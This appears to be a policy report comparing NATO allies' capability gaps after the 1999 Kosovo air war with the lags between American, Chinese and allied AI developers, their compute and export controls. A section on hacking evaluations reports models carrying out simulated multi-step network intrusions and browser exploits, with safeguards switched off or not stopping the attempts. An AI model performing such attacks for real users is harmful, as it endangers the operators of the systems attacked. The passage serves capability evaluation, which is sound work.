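### Guided bombs, darkness and cloud

NATO dropped almost two unguided bombs for every guided one, but guided bombs accounted for 70 per cent of confirmed hits. A guided bomb was therefore more than four times as likely as an unguided one to score a confirmed hit.

The sources disagree about which allies could use precision weapons. Peters and colleagues at one point name only Britain and France alongside the United States, but later mention three European air forces without identifying the third. Cohen and Shelton write more loosely that few allies could use precision weapons in sufficient numbers, or at all. Their wording fits the record better because it allows for air forces with a small stock or a few suitable aircraft. Canada's CF-18s, for example, dropped laser-guided bombs. Britain and France were therefore the main allied users,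 a few others contributed, and most of the allies that sent aircraft had little or no ability to use precision weapons.

Britain and France also had trouble with the weather. Most of their guided bombs were laser-guided and could not be used through cloud, which covered the region for much of the campaign. The American satellite-guided JDAM could, but it was so new that only the B-2s carried it, and they dropped 656. The rest of the American air force also depended heavily on laser guidance, so in this respect the allies were behind only a small part of the American force. Britain also had some Tomahawk cruise missiles, which it had bought from the United States and fired from a submarine.

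Neither the United States nor its allies did well against moving targets. NATO's commander reported hits on 93 tanks and 153 armoured vehicles, but the British general who led the peacekeepers into Kosovo estimated that about 14 tanks and 18 armoured vehicles had been destroyed. American sensors found many of the vehicles, but crews often could not attack because Serbian units had mixed with civilians. So although the allies trailed the United States in 1999, the American network was itself still unfinished.

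### Tankers, jammers and transports

The gap was widest in tankers, which refuel strike aircraft in flight. Refuelling made up 21 per cent of all sorties, more than any other type of mission, because strike crews had to circle while they waited for gaps in the cloud or searched for targets. At the peak, the United States had more than 170 tankers in the operation and the Europeans about 13. According to *Don't Go to War without it*, Canadian pilots bound for Serbia first met an American or French tanker over the Adriatic.

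The Europeans owned 92 tankers, so they left most of their fleet at home. Peters and colleagues blame NATO's slow procedure for requesting aircraft and report that many tankers and crews were not ready to deploy. Buying more tankers would not by itself have solved this problem. The shortage also mattered to the United States. Peters and colleagues calculate that the American fleet would have been 78 tankers short if a war on the scale of the 1991 Gulf War had broken out at the same time.

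American EA-6B Prowlers did all the jamming, which blinds enemy radar with radio noise, and electronic-warfare and air-defence suppression aircraft accompanied nearly every strike. The allies did better at attacking the radars themselves. Germany and Italy flew only 8 per cent of the sorties against air defences but fired more than 35 per cent of the munitions, using Tornado aircraft and American-made HARM missiles that home in on radar signals. Their investment in this narrow speciality gave them a role that the Dutch lacked, although the Dutch flew more sorties than either country.

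The allies had useful reconnaissance drones that could not stay up for long. France and Germany flew 37 per cent of all drone sorties but less than 10 per cent of the flying hours. Their CL-289 drone could fly for 30 minutes at most, so it could not watch a road all day. The German CL-289s flew 237 sorties, often below the cloud where commanders would not send pilots, and about 90 per cent came back with usable information. France also flew about 21 per cent of reconnaissance missions of all kinds, by its own defence ministry's count, so the allied weakness was in endurance and in processing what the sensors collected.

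The allies also had too few transport aircraft. European C-160s performed well, but the United States provided most of the airlift. After Milosevic gave in, the shortage delayed the arrival of the peacekeeping force.

### Incompatible radios and a second set of orders

Part of the gap was in communications between forces. British aircraft secured their radio messages by hopping between frequencies in a way that American secure radios could not follow. Other allied aircraft had no secure radios. Controllers therefore sent aircraft positions and target coordinates over open channels. Serbian forces could listen in, and they sometimes hid before the aircraft arrived. Different branches of the American forces also had radios that did not work together.

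NATO had a secure network for headquarters, but it could carry only 64 kilobits a second. When it became overloaded, American staff printed the target lists and the day's orders and took them to allied officers, who typed them into their own systems. This was too slow for mobile targets.

Other barriers were deliberate. An air campaign normally works from a single daily air tasking order, which lists every flight, but the Kosovo campaign used two. NATO's order covered European aircraft and most American ones. A separate order, for Americans only, covered the B-2s, the F-117 stealth fighters, the American cruise missiles and some support aircraft. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran the air campaign, later acknowledged that American aircraft had appeared on NATO radar screens without warning.

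The United States also kept the master list of targets to itself and showed parts of it to selected allies when it needed their agreement. American officers had some reason to fear leaks, since in 1998 the authorities had arrested a French officer at NATO headquarters on suspicion of passing on the alliance's plans for Kosovo. But the restrictions also slowed the flow of intelligence to Britain, America's closest partner, because staff had to reclassify each item before sharing it. Cohen and Shelton concede that the parallel American and NATO command structures complicated planning. The French defence ministry complained more strongly that the Americans had conducted part of the war outside NATO's framework.

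One dispute over a target suggests what sharing could achieve. France refused to approve an attack on some power lines because a hospital was nearby. It agreed after the Americans described a secret weapon that would short-circuit the lines with graphite fibres and cut the power for only a few hours.

### Why the allies had fallen behind

Ignorance does not explain the gap between the United States and its allies, since Britain, France and others had begun reforming their forces before the war. A senior British admiral told Parliament that Kosovo had changed only the order of Britain's priorities.

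Low European defence spending, the usual explanation for the gap, accounts for only part of it. Between 1990 and 1999, defence spending fell from 2.8 to 1.5 per cent of national income in Germany and from 4.0 to 2.6 per cent in Britain, but it also fell from 5.3 to 3.2 per cent in the United States. Europe still spent about 60 per cent as much as the United States, yet it supplied far less than 60 per cent of the tankers and guided bombs. A shortage of money explains more of the gap in research, where the United States spent about $35 billion a year and the rest of NATO about $9 billion, often on projects that duplicated each other. The US General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, saw European budgets shifting further from research towards the cost of running existing forces.

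The way the Europeans spent their money explains the gap better. They had about two million people in uniform, but conscription laws kept many of them from serving abroad. Their air forces had prepared to help ground troops stop a Soviet invasion, so they had small fighter-bombers and cluster bombs for use against advancing columns, and they flew mostly by day. An air force that expects to fight over its own territory, from its own airfields, has little need for tankers or transports. These air forces had defined their main task in a way that left out distant campaigns, much as Horowitz's idea of a critical task would suggest.

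The allies could keep this arrangement because the United States filled the gaps. Peters and colleagues have no direct evidence that governments planned it that way, but the incentive to do so was strong. An ally that could not carry out a mission lost little except influence, since an American crew would fly it. Because the United States supplied most of the aircraft, it largely decided how to use them, and French and Dutch officials felt shut out of important decisions. Washington pressed the allies to improve their forces, but it also feared that a separate European defence organisation would take money away from NATO.

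American limits on sharing technology mattered much less for weapons than for intelligence and planning. The United States had sold Tomahawks to Britain and HARMs to Germany and Italy, and seven allies planned to buy JDAM kits at about $18,000 each. Allies without guided bombs in 1999 had usually not bought them or had not fitted their aircraft to use them. Allies could buy bombs outright, but they saw American satellite pictures only when the United States chose to share them.

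None of these explanations is enough by itself. The allies lacked equipment mostly because their forces had been built for another war, and reliance on the United States helps explain why their governments were in no hurry to change those forces. Secrecy caused some of the difficulty in working together.

### How long the allies took to catch up

NATO launched its Defence Capabilities Initiative in April 1999, during the bombing. The United States had proposed it ten months earlier, after experience in Bosnia. The initiative listed 58 projects to make allied forces easier to move, supply and connect, but gave them all equal priority. Two years later, according to Peters and colleagues, few allies had made the necessary investments.

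The European Union set a more specific goal in December 1999. By 2003 it wanted to be able to send 50,000 to 60,000 troops abroad within 60 days and keep them there for a year. Allowing for rotation, that required more than 200,000 soldiers. Klaus Naumann, the German general who had chaired NATO's military committee, warned that reaching the goal could take ten years. The EU has never deployed a force of that size.

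At a summit in Prague in November 2002, NATO replaced its long list with more specific promises from individual governments. The allies made the fastest progress on guided bombs, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq gave them a reason to. Norway's F-16s had flown only patrols over the Balkans in 1999, but they dropped laser-guided bombs in Afghanistan in January 2003. British aircraft used satellite-guided bombs in Iraq that spring. France had expected its own all-weather weapon, the AASM, in 2004 but first used it in combat in 2008, in Afghanistan.

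Transport aircraft took much longer. European governments had been discussing a large military transport since the early 1980s. In 2001 Airbus expected to deliver the first A400M in 2006, but France did not receive it until 2013. In the meantime, Britain leased American C-17s, and a group of allies chartered giant Antonov aircraft from Ukrainian and Russian operators. These arrangements gave them heavy transport without having to build it, but some of them relied on companies from Russia, which NATO would later regard as its main threat.

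Libya was a second test in 2011. NATO bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces for seven months, and this time the allies were able to carry out most of the strikes after the opening days. NATO used only guided munitions, and Norway alone dropped several hundred. But the United States still supplied about three-quarters of the tankers and of the reconnaissance. In June Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, complained that many allies were running short of munitions after eleven weeks, and that the air operations centre in Italy had needed extra targeting specialists, mainly Americans. Twelve years after Kosovo, many allies had guided munitions but lacked deep stocks of them and enough people trained to choose targets.

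Libya was an easy opponent because it had weak air defences and was close to Italian airfields, so the campaign there is limited evidence of how the allies would have fared in a harder war. Gates also pointed out that fewer than half of the members had taken part. Some governments, including Germany's, chose not to, so the number of participants reflects willingness as well as ability.

Measured from 1999, the parts of the gap narrowed at very different speeds:

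| What most allies lacked in 1999 | What changed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Guided bombs | Smaller air forces used them in Afghanistan from 2003 and in Libya in 2011 | 4 to 12 |
| Guided bombs for cloudy weather | Britain used them in 2003, France in 2008 | 4 to 9 |
| Large transport aircraft | The A400M entered service in 2013 | 14, and only partly |
| Tankers | A shared fleet based in the Netherlands received its first aircraft in 2020 | 21, and only partly |
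| Drones that can watch a wide area for many hours | Britain flew American-made Reapers from 2007; NATO's own Global Hawks were ready for first use in 2021 | 8 to 22 |
| Secure, compatible communications | Shared data links spread with new and upgraded aircraft | Gradual, with no clear date |
| Jamming aircraft | No European ally had an equivalent of the American Growler, the Prowler's successor, by 2025 | Not closed |
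| Full access to American plans and intelligence | Still depends on American policy | Not closed |

By 2025 at least five European allies were flying the F-35, the American stealth fighter, so some of them had better strike aircraft than most American squadrons had flown over Kosovo. Yet in March 2025 the European Commission still listed airlift, refuelling and intelligence among Europe's gaps, which are largely the shortages that Peters and colleagues described in 2001. In June 2025 NATO members promised to raise their core defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP by 2035. That will test how far low spending explains the gaps, since most members spent far less while these gaps persisted.

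The allies were wealthy, bound to the United States by treaty and able to buy much of its equipment, yet they needed between four years and more than two decades to acquire the capabilities they lacked. They acquired weapons that fitted existing aircraft first and equipment that supported other countries' aircraft last, perhaps because no single government gained enough from paying for that support. These dates may be a poor measure of difficulty, because the allies faced no serious threat for most of the period and could usually borrow what they lacked. We cannot tell from the record how fast they would have moved if they had been cut off.

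One clue is the Galileo satellite navigation system, which European governments paid for so they would not depend on GPS. They had much less reason to fear that Washington would withhold tankers from a war it was fighting alongside them, and they waited two decades to build a shared tanker fleet.

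## Measured lags between leading and following AI developers

Followers in AI have usually matched a given leading model within two years, and recently within months. NATO's European members took much longer to fill the military gaps that the Kosovo war exposed. But the countries that keep up in AI have changed, and several that did in 2021 no longer do.

### Reproducing GPT-3

At the end of May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as any comparable model. OpenAI rented out access but did not publish the weights, so anybody else who wanted such a model had to train one.

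| Developer | Country | Model and size | Announced | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | PanGu-α, 200 billion | April 2021 | 11 |
| Naver | South Korea | HyperCLOVA, 204 billion | May 2021 | 12 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Jurassic-1, 178 billion | August 2021 | 14 |
| DeepMind | Britain | Gopher, 280 billion | December 2021 | 18 |
| Meta | United States | OPT, 175 billion | May 2022 | 23 |
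| BigScience, an international group | France (public supercomputer) | BLOOM, 176 billion | July 2022 | 25 |

Model size is a crude measure of whether two models are equally capable. Huawei's model learned from much less text than GPT-3, and Huawei and Naver trained mainly on Chinese and Korean respectively, so it is hard to rank either model against GPT-3. Meta set out to match GPT-3 and took two years, although OpenAI had published an outline of the method and Meta had plenty of chips. Hardware failures forced Meta's engineers to restart the two-month training run by hand at least 35 times. Handling such failures takes the kind of practical knowledge that Gilli and Gilli call tacit.

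DeepMind trained Gopher in late 2020, about half a year after GPT-3 appeared, but did not announce it until a year later. A lag measured from announcement dates can therefore be wrong by a year if one developer waits longer than another to announce its models.

By mid-2022, a model of GPT-3's size existed in at least six countries. OpenAI was already working on newer models, and it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Matching a single model is easier than keeping up with a developer that continues to improve, and measuring how far followers lag requires a scale that covers many models over several years.

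### How the index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index has to compare models that took different tests. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which students answer different questions. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous analyst's essay, explains the parts. Each model has one number for its capability. Each test has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. In its usual form the model is:

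expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 12 per cent, one at 140 should score 50 per cent, and one at 150 about 88 per cent. Models at 165 and 170 should both score over 99 per cent, so their scores on this test would barely differ. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best predict all the known scores, so a model can be given a capability value without having taken every test. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 fixes the scale.

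Epoch AI used the index to measure China's lag day by day from 2023 to December 2025. The frontier models were all American, and Chinese models trailed them by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

The same data can show how long each American record stood before a Chinese model beat it. These waits come from the scores that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026:

| American record | Released | First Chinese model with a higher score | Released | Wait in months |
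|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 18 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | April 2026 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 2026 | 6 |
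| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 5 |

Epoch AI's own figure for the GPT-4 lag is 14 months because it treats scores within one point as equal and used an earlier version of the scores.

The waits have shortened since 2025, but the table slightly overstates this. It includes only records that a Chinese model has already beaten, so recent records appear only if the wait was short. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, was still ahead of every Chinese model in mid-August, so it is not in the table. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Kimi K3 is 154.7 to 159.7, a spread equal to about four months of progress at the frontier.

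Four Chinese companies appear in the table. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among three companies, while dozens of Chinese firms build competitive models. The national lag may therefore barely change if one Chinese developer fails.

### Eight points, or how many months?

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and nearly all leading American models are closed, so the lag between open-weight and closed models is close to the lag between the two countries. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points.

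Those two figures seem to conflict. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so eight points should take 8 ÷ 14 of a year, or almost seven months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's lenient test for catching up, which an open model can pass even if it is probably a little worse than the closed one. The strict version of the test gives a lag of six months.

The remaining month probably arises because a trend line rises every day, while the actual frontier stays flat until somebody releases a better model. On 28 May 2026, the last day of the study, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. The frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag was a little over six months. The best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had 159.4 points, and the gap of 7.8 points would take 6.6 months to close at the trend rate. The measured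 lag is a little shorter because it starts only when a new release passes the follower's score, and the frontier stays flat until then.

scaling01 found the same effect with Kimi K3. By the release dates of the American models just below and just above it, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. By trend lines fitted to each country's best models, the Chinese frontier was 6.1 months behind.

For forecasters, six or seven months is the safer estimate of the lag in the early 2026 data. The four-month figure measures only how recent a closed model has to be to be clearly distinguishable from the best open one in the data.

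### Public tests and private ones

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. In its technical report, DeepSeek rated the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, close to GPT-5.

CAISI used nine tests in five fields and gave each field equal weight. Its statistical method resembles Epoch AI's but gives each question only a difficulty, with no slope. It chose the tests before it saw the results and included two that developers could not easily have trained on. These are six of the nine:

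| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics contest (PUMaC) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, mostly unpublished) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
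| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

The three models score almost the same on the older public tests, partly because their scores are close to the maximum. On the unpublished tests and the hacking challenges, DeepSeek's model scores around half as high as GPT-5.5. One likely reason for the wider gap is that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, deliberately or not. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so its own lag estimates may be too short.

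CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls on China, so its findings are worth checking against an outside source. Epoch AI gives V4 Pro 149.2 points, just under the 150 it gives GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old at the time. CAISI and Epoch AI agree closely about this model, but they differ about China's position because Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 a little higher than V4 Pro, which CAISI called the best Chinese model it had evaluated.

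CAISI had reached a similar verdict on Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. The model was the best from China when it came out, but CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in hacking and mathematics.

### Hacking skills

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, trailed leading closed models in hacking ability by four or seven months, depending on the kind of task. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, it did about as well as the best closed models from February 2026. On simulated attacks with many steps, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

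UK AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them. But they are closer to a real attack, and a model that performs each step well may still fail to complete twenty hours' worth of work. The institute also warns that GLM-5.2 matched models that predate a large jump in hacking ability, which came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

Kimi K3, released in July, was the first test of whether an open-weight developer could follow that jump quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

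In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17, and the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American models did so in six or seven. The network had no defenders. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models would do less for an ordinary customer than they did in the test. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

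UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months. Kimi K3 was clearly better than the previous open-weight leader but clearly short of the level reached in the April jump. That jump came three months before Kimi K3 appeared, so Kimi K3's lag in hacking was at least three months, and probably longer.

### One model, several lags

Different tests of Kimi K3 give very different impressions of how far behind it was:

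| Measure | Kimi K3's position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's own 35 tests | Ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12; all three were less than two months old |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old |

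scaling01 blames the choice of tests. Moonshot's 35 include 24 on images and on acting as an agent, and none on hacking or advanced mathematics. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, gives 58 per cent of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short programming problems, where Chinese developers have concentrated. scaling01 considers that index a good guide to everyday usefulness and a poor one to general capability. This seems fair, but for many offices and armies everyday usefulness is what counts.

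Measured lags also depend on the testers' set-up. A model that works as an agent needs software that lets it run commands, and a limit on how much it may read and write. CAISI gave all its models the same software and limit on each test. It reports that its scores for fixing bugs tend to be lower than other testers', probably for this reason. UK AISI did not adapt its set-up to the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly underrate them. A country that writes good software around a second-rank model may get more from it than the measured lag suggests.

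None of these lags account for cost. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far, but a user could make about seventy attempts with it for the same money.

### Percentages

The 2.7 per cent gap between the best American and Chinese models, which many news reports repeated in 2026, is based on users' preferences on the Arena website, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce ratings like those of chess players. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

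Under the usual chess formula, a lead of 39 points means voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time, a small but real edge. The gap as a percentage means very little, because only differences between ratings matter and the starting point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, voters' choices would be the same, but the percentage gap would fall to 1.6 per cent.

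Voters who ask easy questions may also miss differences in ability. Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting that developers can raise their Arena ratings by adapting to the site. It writes that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of rankings several times, but State of AI Report found that no Chinese model had reached first place on Arena at its last update. In Stanford HAI's own figures for February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind the leader.

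Bloomberg Intelligence also publishes a percentage for the gap between US and Chinese AI. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a gap of 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. By October it was about 3 per cent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which links the fall to DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September.

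These percentages appear to compare test scores. If so, they can fall even when the follower remains just as many months behind. On the imaginary test described earlier, a leader at 150 and a follower at 145 would score 88 and 73 per cent. If both gained 15 points, they would score 99 and 98 per cent. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to about one, although the lag in months would be the same.

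### Estimates from autumn 2026

The most recent estimates range from two to nine months. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that China was two to three months behind and had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Epoch AI's scores show a lag of at most 14 months, which contradicts his earlier figure. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, said Chinese models were still weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use, which is consistent with CAISI's results.

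At the pessimistic end, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a middle figure from Mozilla.

Lag estimates vary partly because they measure different things. Some measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Others project how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which depends on how fast the follower improves. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind by the first measure, but projected that Chinese models would need 11 months, until March 2027, to match Mythos Preview, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months.

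Measured lags also depend on whether unreleased models are counted. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April for selected organisations only. scaling01 estimates its score at 161, a level no publicly available model reached until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. Once a Chinese model reaches 161, its lag will be about two months longer if counted from 24 February rather than 23 April. Chinese developers may also hold models back, but outsiders don't know how many.

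### Where America's allies stand

Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into "producer states" (the United States and China) and "dependent states" (everyone else). The division is recent on Epoch AI's capability scale. Falcon-40B, an Emirati model released in May 2023, scored 104. The first Chinese model on the scale was released a week later and scored 90. Falcon-180B reached 112 that September, and an Alibaba model overtook it within three weeks. The last Emirati model with a score was released in May 2024.

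France kept up for longer. Its leading developer is Mistral AI, a company founded in 2023:

| Mistral model | Released | Score | Months since the American frontier passed that score | Best Chinese score that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 121.0 | 11 | 117.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | 3½ | 125.3 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | 8 | 139.7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | 16 | 151.0 |

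In July 2024 Mistral was ahead of every Chinese developer and less than four months behind the American frontier. By April 2026 it was 16 months behind, roughly level with o1 from December 2024. It had improved by about eight points a year, while the frontier had improved by 14. As with the Chinese models, the gap looks much smaller on Arena, a preference ranking, than on harder tests. Mistral had 1,416 points on Arena in March 2026, against DeepSeek's 1,424.

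Britain's position depends on whether Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, counts as British. Epoch AI's December 2025 data listed DeepMind's models under both countries, but by May 2026 Epoch listed them under the United States alone. Under the earlier listing, Britain shared the top-ranked model for about three weeks in late 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro led the index. Among independent British developers, Stability AI reached 117 in July 2023 with a version of Meta's Llama 2.

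Epoch AI's scores to mid-August 2026 include no models from South Korea, Japan or Canada, although Naver and LG in South Korea, Preferred Networks in Japan and Cohere in Canada all build language models. Epoch AI scores only models with enough public test results, so their absence does not show how many months they lag. It suggests that few testers regard these models as contenders for the frontier. Naver needed only a year to build a model of GPT-3's size. But the cost of a leading model has since grown by a factor of two to three and a half every year, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, so a developer that could afford to build a frontier model in 2021 may now be far from able to.

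## Computing power as a barrier, and the ways round it

Compute accounts for much of the rising cost of a leading model, so the ability to build one depends heavily on having the chips. Analysts measure compute in equivalents of the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022, because newer chips do several times as much work. Stanford HAI (2026) put the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and found it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put it at about 20 million by May 2026.

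### Who holds the chips

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of frontier compute, which agrees with Epoch AI's survey of large clusters. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

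Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer count, based on customs records and China's own chip production, in which 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. That leaves a larger share for other countries than the 90 per cent figure does, but American companies own some of the data centres there. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

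The gap in computing power between the largest sites is wider than the gap between the countries. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They then matched the buildings' opening dates to Huawei's chip sales and estimated that the campus had about 113,000 working chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents.

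| Site | Country | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | United States | About 1.1 million |
| Horinger (Huawei) | China | 81,000 (90 per cent range 36,000 to 141,000) |
| ABCI 3.0 (public research machine) | Japan | About 6,000 |

Horinger therefore has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, or about 12 per cent at the top of the range. The estimate is weakest on the type of chip, which satellite images cannot show. But Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The Japanese figure comes from *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which lists 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. Japan also has private clusters.

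### What a shortage of chips prevents

The final training run is probably not China's main constraint, though it gets the most attention. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. If the chips at Horinger ran at a third of their peak speed, they would finish 10^26 operations in about six weeks, compared with three days for Colossus 2.

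Smaller states could manage some of these runs too. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. Japan's public machine could supply that many hours in 19 days.

Research experiments take a lot of compute. Before the final training run, researchers train many smaller models to find out which changes help, and most of the changes don't. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of it went on the final runs of released models. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer with a tenth of a rival's compute has to run fewer or smaller experiments, so it will tend to find improvements later.

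Once a model exists, compute limits how many people can use it. The chips running it must hold all its weights in memory. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, so ten of Huawei's newest chips would barely hold one copy. Epoch AI explains that the chips first read the user's text, which mostly takes arithmetic, and then write the answer piece by piece, repeatedly reading the weights from memory. The speed of this second step depends on high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips beside the processor.

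Agents multiply the computing load. If 10,000 officials each asked a model 20 questions a day and each answer were 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, the model would produce 200 million tokens a day. If each official instead had one agent producing 50 tokens a second around the clock, the daily total would be 43 billion, over 200 times as many.

A state can therefore match a model and still be unable to deploy it widely, because training happens once but running the model takes computing power for every user, every hour. With about seven times China's compute, the United States could run about seven times as many copies of an equally demanding model. China already shows signs of a shortage. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.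 Epoch AI also estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, though low prices may explain part of that.

### Controls on chips and weights

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that fell below the limits, including the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, tightened the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It also began requiring licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Nvidia then designed another weaker chip, the H20. The United States restricted it in April 2025 and relented in July, but by then China had its own reasons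 to discourage imports and restricted the chip itself.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea | Almost unrestricted |
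| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, Israel, India and Singapore | A national cap of about 50,000 H100-class chips to 2027, with more for companies that met security conditions |
| Embargoed | China, Russia, Iran and others | Almost none |

The tiers divided NATO, since Poland, Portugal and Greece were in the middle one. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that BIS used such broad controls because restricting everybody and then granting exemptions let it make data-centre operators report where their chips were and keep Chinese equipment out.

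The framework also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted open-weight models. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models of 2026 would have been below that threshold, so a rule based on training compute would have missed many of the models it was meant to cover.

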